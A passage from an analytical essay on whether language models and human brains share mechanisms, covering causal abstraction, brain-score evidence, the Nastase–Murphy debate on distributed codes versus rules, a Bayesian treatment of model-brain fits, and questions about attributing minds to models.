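Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" for the parts of a model that together produce a particular ability. Under a strict standard called causal abstraction, a circuit carries out a given procedure only if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the procedure. This resembles Kaplan and Craver's requirement for models of the brain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this is an all-or-nothing test, although other researchers have proposed measures of how close a network comes to passing. It also points out that comparing two networks this way normally requires fully interpreting each one first.

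A model and a person share a causal organisation only if the same procedure passes this test in both. None of the comparisons described here shows that. The work on addition comes closest on the model's side, because swapping a feature had the predicted effect, but nobody has made the corresponding change in a person. Tuckute and colleagues changed what people read and measured the effect on their brains, but used GPT-2 XL only to make predictions. The parallels with episodic and working memory are analogies, supported by similar patterns or functions.

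Research comparing the mechanisms of language models and human cognition still seems to be at an early stage. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing mechanisms in language models, lists explicit comparisons between circuits and human cognitive systems as future work. It suggests looking for circuits that work like human working memory or control of attention.

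A more modest approach is to ask whether models separate their abilities as brains do. The brain's language network responds only weakly to arithmetic, and *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) looks for a similar separation in language models. The study measures how many parts the circuits share. Because circuits can share many parts but use them differently, it also uses a causal measure, cross-task faithfulness, which tests whether the circuit for one task can perform another. Even a clear separation would show only which abilities rely on the same parts, so a model could keep language and arithmetic apart, as the brain does, and still add by a method that people don't use.

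Memory may offer a better chance of a matched experiment, because language models and human brains can be damaged in similar ways. Researchers could disable a language model's induction heads and compare its recall of lists with that of patients who have hippocampal injuries. If both lost the tendency to move from one item to the next but could still recognise items they had encountered before, the effects of damage, as well as the similar recall curves, would support the parallel between induction heads and human recall.

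## What may be concluded from a match between model and brain?

Nobody has yet made the same change inside a language model and a person and shown that it has the same effect. Claims that the two share a mechanism therefore depend mainly on how well models predict human data. Nastase and colleagues, for example, argued in *Neuron* in October 2026 that language models and brains represent language in the same kind of code, and that both acquire it by learning the statistics of language use. Elliot Murphy, who studies how the brain handles syntax, replied that a match with brain activity can constrain hypotheses about the brain's mechanism but can't identify that mechanism. He also objected that Nastase and colleagues sometimes claim more than their own caveat allows.

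### The case for a shared code

Nastase and colleagues call the shared code a neural population code, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents each word or sentence. No single unit has a fixed meaning, and the same unit might respond to plural nouns, words about food and polite requests. Relations between patterns carry much of the information. For example, subtracting the pattern for "male" from the pattern for "king" and adding the pattern for "female" gives roughly the pattern for "queen".

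Much of the evidence that brains use population codes doesn't involve language models. Neuroscientists have found such codes in vision and in the control of movement. Recordings from single neurons in language areas also show that one neuron can respond to several linguistic features, and that its response depends on context.

Nastase and colleagues connect the brain's code with a model's by citing a study of Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. In that study, Goldstein and colleagues took activations from three places in Whisper, representing sounds, speech and words in context, and used them to predict electrode recordings from about 100 hours of natural conversation. All three predicted brain activity much better than labels for phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another) or parts of speech. Whisper doesn't use such labels internally, but the researchers could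 partly recover phonemes from its speech activations and parts of speech from its word activations. Nastase and colleagues conclude that these categories are approximate by-products of a continuous code.

The comparison between phoneme labels and a speech model's activations is weaker evidence against linguistic categories than it seems. A label identifies only a sound, while the activations can also reflect how someone pronounced it. A brain that sorted speech into phonemes would still respond to details of pronunciation, so the activations could predict its activity better than the labels do.

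Nastase and colleagues put an explicit limit on their claim. They accept that an encoding model shows only that a language model and the brain capture some of the same features of what people read or hear. By itself, it doesn't show that the brain has a similar architecture or algorithm. They concede that language models and brains differ substantially in four respects:

| | Language model | Person |
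|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Exact access to thousands of earlier tokens | Has to condense what was said almost at once |
| Learning rule | A simple procedure for updating weights | Biological learning, which this procedure doesn't strictly follow |
| Objective | Predict the next token | Also to win a caretaker's attention and get on with others |
| Training data | Text that would take a person thousands of years to read | Far less language, together with sights, sounds and actions |

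They argue that both systems have nevertheless converged on a similar format, a distributed code with many dimensions, as a solution to the same learning problem.

### How much of the case depends on the match?

The brain very probably uses population codes for language, but brain scores are not the main evidence for this. Nearly every neural network has distributed activations, including networks that have never processed a sentence. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared models trained on English with models trained on computer code. In two datasets of brain responses to sentences, the English-trained models predicted brain activity better at almost every stage of the network. The code-trained models scored about as well as networks with random weights.

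All these models have distributed activations, so that format can't explain why only some matched the brain well. The difference came from what they had learned, so *Language, Not Code Abstraction* treats the result as evidence about the effects of training data, "not as a mechanism shared with people".

The match is also weak evidence that the shared code has many dimensions, since Paris and Finn needed only a few percent of a model's dimensions to recover its full brain score. If brain recordings are too coarse to reveal the other dimensions, evidence for a high-dimensional code has to come from another source.

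Some findings fit the idea of a distributed code less well. Certain neurons appear to respond to a single concept, and damage to a small part of the brain can impair a very specific ability. Nastase and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest building language models in which fewer units are active at once and units with similar functions lie close together. The proposal is reasonable, but it also means that current models may lack some of the organisation that matters in the brain.

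The other part of the claim is that people acquire this code through statistical learning. Language models show that a system can learn fluent language without any built-in grammar, which seriously challenges the view that this is impossible. But people need not use the same method. For example, the counting program adds 47 and 38 without carrying, which is no evidence of whether a pupil carries. Nastase and colleagues themselves describe the role of prediction in children's language learning as an active area of research.

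### Can a distributed code contain rules?

A native speaker says "the keys to the cabinet were missing", matching the verb to "keys" and not to the nearer word "cabinet". Linguists often explain this with a rule, which Nastase and colleagues define as a compact symbolic statement that extends beyond experience. They instead explain it with a convention, a complex regularity learned from experience, and argue that language models learn conventions and not rules. On their account, a network that has learned conventions handles a new sentence by placing it among sentences it has already learned.

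In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for rules by pointing out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This suggests that people have a structure, "X loves Y", into which they can put any names. Nastase and colleagues reply that it matters which words go into the structure, since "Tyler loves pancakes" is sensible and "Pancakes love Tyler" is not. But to notice that the second sentence is odd, a reader has to work out that the pancakes are doing the loving. The example shows that meaning affects how acceptable people find a sentence, which is compatible with a structure that accepts any noun.

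A small invented network shows why a distributed code does not exclude rules. Let John be 1, Mary 2 and Ann 3. One unit holds the sum of the lover's number and the loved person's number, and the other holds the difference:

| Sentence | Unit A (sum) | Unit B (difference) |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Mary loves John | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| John loves Ann | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

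Neither unit represents the lover alone, but (A + B)/2 always gives the lover's number, and (A − B)/2 gives the loved person's. The network can swap the roles in any sentence just by changing the sign of unit B. This would also work for person number 50, whom the network had never encountered. The code is distributed, and the operation is a rule that applies to any pair of names.

Whether real language models do anything similar is an empirical question. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that networks trained without symbols can develop an implicit symbolic structure. In Anthropic's study, Claude added 36 and 59 using a rule-like process for the last digit and a much less rule-like one for the rough size of the answer, so a single network may contain both kinds of process.

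Nastase and colleagues anticipate the objection that a language model could be one way of implementing a symbolic system. They answer that the two differ at all three of Marr's levels. A symbolic system is meant to find the rules of grammar and manipulates separate symbols, while a language model is trained to produce accurate probabilities and transforms lists of numbers. This answer describes how developers design and train the network, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of what procedure the trained network has learned.

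They also rightly warn that recovering grammatical relations from attention heads does not show that the heads compute with those relations. For the same reason, predicting brain activity from a model's activations does not show that the brain computes with anything like those activations.

In *Shadow of the (Hierarchical) Tree*, Murphy (2024) proposed an alternative in which the brain combines two codes, with the timing of its rhythms carrying symbolic structure and population activity carrying the statistics of word sequences. If so, an encoding model might predict the population activity well but miss the symbolic code entirely. Nastase and colleagues concede that most text-based models lack the brain's rhythms, so we can't infer from a good match between such a model and the brain whether those rhythms carry syntax.

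Murphy (2026) argues that a sufficiently explicit algebraic account of syntax would limit which neural mechanisms are possible, but describes the programme as speculative and open to revision. The proposal needs direct evidence, because the weaknesses in the case for a purely statistical code are not evidence for Murphy's account.

### Does the conclusion go beyond the caveat?

Murphy's second objection is fair. Nastase and colleagues limit their claim to a shared format, but then conclude that refining algebraic and symbolic theories won't explain how language emerges from neural activity. That is a claim about which procedures the brain uses, and a shared format can't establish it. They also conclude that the success of language models is "rooted in the same computational principles that govern biological brains", and say that if language models can do without the constructs of formal linguistics,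 "perhaps the brain does not need them either". These two remarks are easier to defend, because "principles" could refer only to distributed codes and statistical learning, and "perhaps" marks the second remark as a suggestion.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Linguistics and Human Brain*. They accept good predictions as evidence that language models capture dimensions relevant to human language, but want behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence for claims about mechanism. They also describe findings that would favour one linguistic theory over another. For example, theories that emphasise grammatical structure would gain support if the complexity of a sentence's structure explained brain activity that the predictability and meaning of its words did not.

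Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued that language models can serve as model systems. According to University of Maryland Linguistics' *Maryland responds: linguistics and LLMs*, Philip Resnik considers this claim clearly false at the level of implementation, poorly motivated at the level of algorithms and problematic at the computational level. On his view, language models are good candidates for tools but not for cognitive models. His objection about implementation is hard to dispute, but it would count against every computer model of the mind. His objection about algorithms matters more here, and "poorly motivated" is a fair description because existing experiments have neither established nor ruled out a shared algorithm.

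### Inferring a mechanism from a good fit

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin have examined the logic of comparisons between models and brains. Researchers often reason that if a model works like the brain, its activations will predict brain activity. When the activations do predict it, they conclude that the model works like the brain. This mistake is called affirming the consequent, and it has the same form as "If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet, so it rained." The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone may have washed the street.

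If any model that works like the brain must predict brain activity, then a model that fails to predict it doesn't work like the brain. In practice the premise is doubtful, because noisy recordings or an unsuitable measure could make a correct model fail. In the podcast recordings that Jia used, one listener's brain failed as a model of another's.

Scientists rarely need a strict proof, and a good fit can still make a shared mechanism more probable. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let M be the hypothesis that the model and the brain share a stated mechanism, R the hypothesis that they don't, and S a high brain score:

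P(M | S) = P(S | M) P(M) / [P(S | M) P(M) + P(S | R) P(R)]

Here P(M) is the probability of a shared mechanism before the experiment, and P(M | S) is its probability after a high score. Suppose P(M) is 0.2, and a model that shares the mechanism has a 0.9 chance of a high score. If models with other mechanisms score high 60 percent of the time, the result is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 0.27. If they do so only 10 percent of the time, it is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The same formula gives the effect of a low score:

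| How often models with other mechanisms score high | Probability of a shared mechanism after a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60 percent | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 10 percent | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate how heavily the strength of the evidence depends on the rivals' performance. In the top row, the experiment provides no evidence about mechanism, however high the score. Much of the evidence on ordinary brain scores suggests that rivals often do well. Simple features of the text accounted for most of GPT-2 XL's score in three well-known datasets, and very different vision models matched most visual areas about equally well. Most of the studies that Nastase checked had avoided shuffled splits, but even without them, many mechanisms can achieve the same score.

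More studies help only if they are independent. In the 60 percent case, a high score multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Ten independent high scores would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.94. But if all ten models scored high because they represented the same word meanings, a model with a different mechanism that represented those meanings would also have scored high all ten times. The probability would stay close to 0.27, its value after one high score.

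According to the "Platonic" hypothesis, networks that learn from different data come to represent the same underlying structure. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, supports the idea that models and brains share such abstract structure. If every good learner of language arrives at similar representations, models with quite different mechanisms should all match the brain. The match would then be real and interesting, but we could learn very little from it about how either system produces its representations.

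Research on anticipation shows how hard it is to find a result that only one mechanism predicts. Encoding models can predict some brain activity before a listener hears the next word, but a model fitted to activity before the word doesn't predict activity after it. Nastase and colleagues think this result fits their theory, because the brain would be preparing for many possible words without choosing one. The result would also fit a brain that chose a single word but stored its guess in a different form from the word it later heard. An experiment could separate these accounts by using sentences with two equally likely endings and testing whether the activity before the ending reflects both or only one.

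The hypothesis also has to be specific. "Both systems use distributed codes" was already probable, so a match can raise its probability only slightly. "Both use attention heads" is very improbable to begin with, given what we know about neurons. Brain scores could be most useful for hypotheses between these extremes, such as the idea that both systems first identify a word and then combine it with its context. Raugel and colleagues' finding that deeper layers match later brain activity is more direct evidence about this hypothesis than an ordinary brain score.

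### Language models as organisms to study

Toneva proposes a use for language models that doesn't require them to work like brains. The designers of a traditional computational model start with a hypothesis and build in the mechanism they want to test. Nobody designed a language model's mechanisms this way, so Toneva compares the model to a mouse or a fruit fly, a complex system that researchers have to investigate before they can learn anything from it about people. They would find out what the model computes, interfere with that computation, and work out which parts are relevant to the brain.

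It makes sense to measure the brain score first and treat a high score as a reason to look inside the model. Toneva's work on word length shows that researchers who stop at the score can be misled. Toneva admits that her group noticed the misleading match with the auditory cortex only because scientists already understand that area fairly well. A similar mistake about a less understood area could easily go unnoticed.

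Findings in mice often apply to people because the two species inherited many of the same genes, cells and organs from a common ancestor. A language model has no ancestor in common with people. It learned from text that people wrote, which gives a reason to expect similar knowledge of language but much less reason to expect similar processes. Each mechanism that researchers discover in a language model must therefore be tested in people.

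Toneva uses brain-tuning, which trains language models on brain recordings, to make them more suitable as model organisms for studying the brain. She reports that the layers of brain-tuned models correspond more closely to the brain's order of processing than those of ordinary models. If the training didn't target that order directly, this is better evidence of a similar mechanism than a higher brain score. The method needs a large number of recordings, and Toneva says that researchers are still working out how to map models and brains onto each other meaningfully.

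### Is a language model "just a next-token predictor"?

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that a simple objective can produce a complex system. They are answering critics who think all these comparisons are pointless because a language model merely predicts the next token. Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, but calling people "next-child producers" explains little about human thought. A network may need complex internal processes to predict text well, especially text whose writers had goals and beliefs.

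They add that the description is now often false, since developers also train models with human feedback and with rewards for correct answers. Critics who make the related complaint that models only repeat what they have memorised should show how far a model relies on memory and why that rules out cognition, given that people also use memory in tests meant to measure reasoning.

These replies answer a bad argument well, but Hussain and colleagues say that they make no positive case for cognition in language models, and they don't ask whether it would resemble human cognition. If the training objective doesn't determine how a system works, as they argue, critics can't dismiss a model because it learned by prediction, but supporters also can't infer a human-like mechanism from brains also predicting words.

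Hussain and colleagues suggest that learning to predict human text might give models goals similar to ours, and cite work in which such learning brought models closer to human brain activity. That work supports the idea that models and people represent language similarly, but it doesn't show that they share goals. Showing that a model has a goal would require evidence that the goal guides what the model does across many situations.

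### What does this mean for attributing minds to models?

People often judge whether a being has thoughts or feelings from what it does. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that this method is unreliable for language models, because the models learned from so much text in which people describe their inner lives. A chatbot may write that it is in pain because people write such things. The statement is weak evidence of pain if a model without feelings would be about as likely to write it as a model with them. The same objection doesn't apply to an animal that protects an injured leg, because it didn't learn to do so from human descriptions of pain.

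This argument limits what ordinary behaviour can show, but it doesn't show that language models have no feelings. It is also weaker for behaviour that a model could not have copied. If a model solves a problem that is new to it, that is evidence of some ability to solve problems, though not evidence that it feels anything.

In a 2023 report on consciousness in AI, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues looked inside the systems instead. They derived a list of indicators from neuroscientific theories that researchers can look for in a system's design. According to global workspace theory, for example, a conscious system needs a workspace of limited capacity that makes its contents available to many specialised processes. A model can't acquire such a workspace merely by imitating people who talk about their experiences. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for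 consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. However, the indicators are only as reliable as the theories behind them, and those theories conflict.

Butlin and colleagues also assumed that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Anyone who accepts this assumption, a version of functionalism, has to decide how detailed the match in computations must be. Some theories require recurrent processing, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. While a transformer processes one token, its activations pass through the layers in a single direction, but each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next. This counts as feedback if the transformer is described coarsely, but a more detailed description shows that it lacks the kind that occurs within the brain's sensory areas. Better measurements can't settle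 which description matters, because that depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

A mind might also work quite differently from ours. Hussain and colleagues use a notion of cognition that includes other animals, and warn against treating human thought as too special to occur in any other system. A low brain score would therefore not show that a language model lacks a mind.

A high score in the language network would show little about a model's reasoning. A language model could match that network perfectly and still lack whatever allowed Kean and colleagues' two patients to reason after they had lost most of their grammar.
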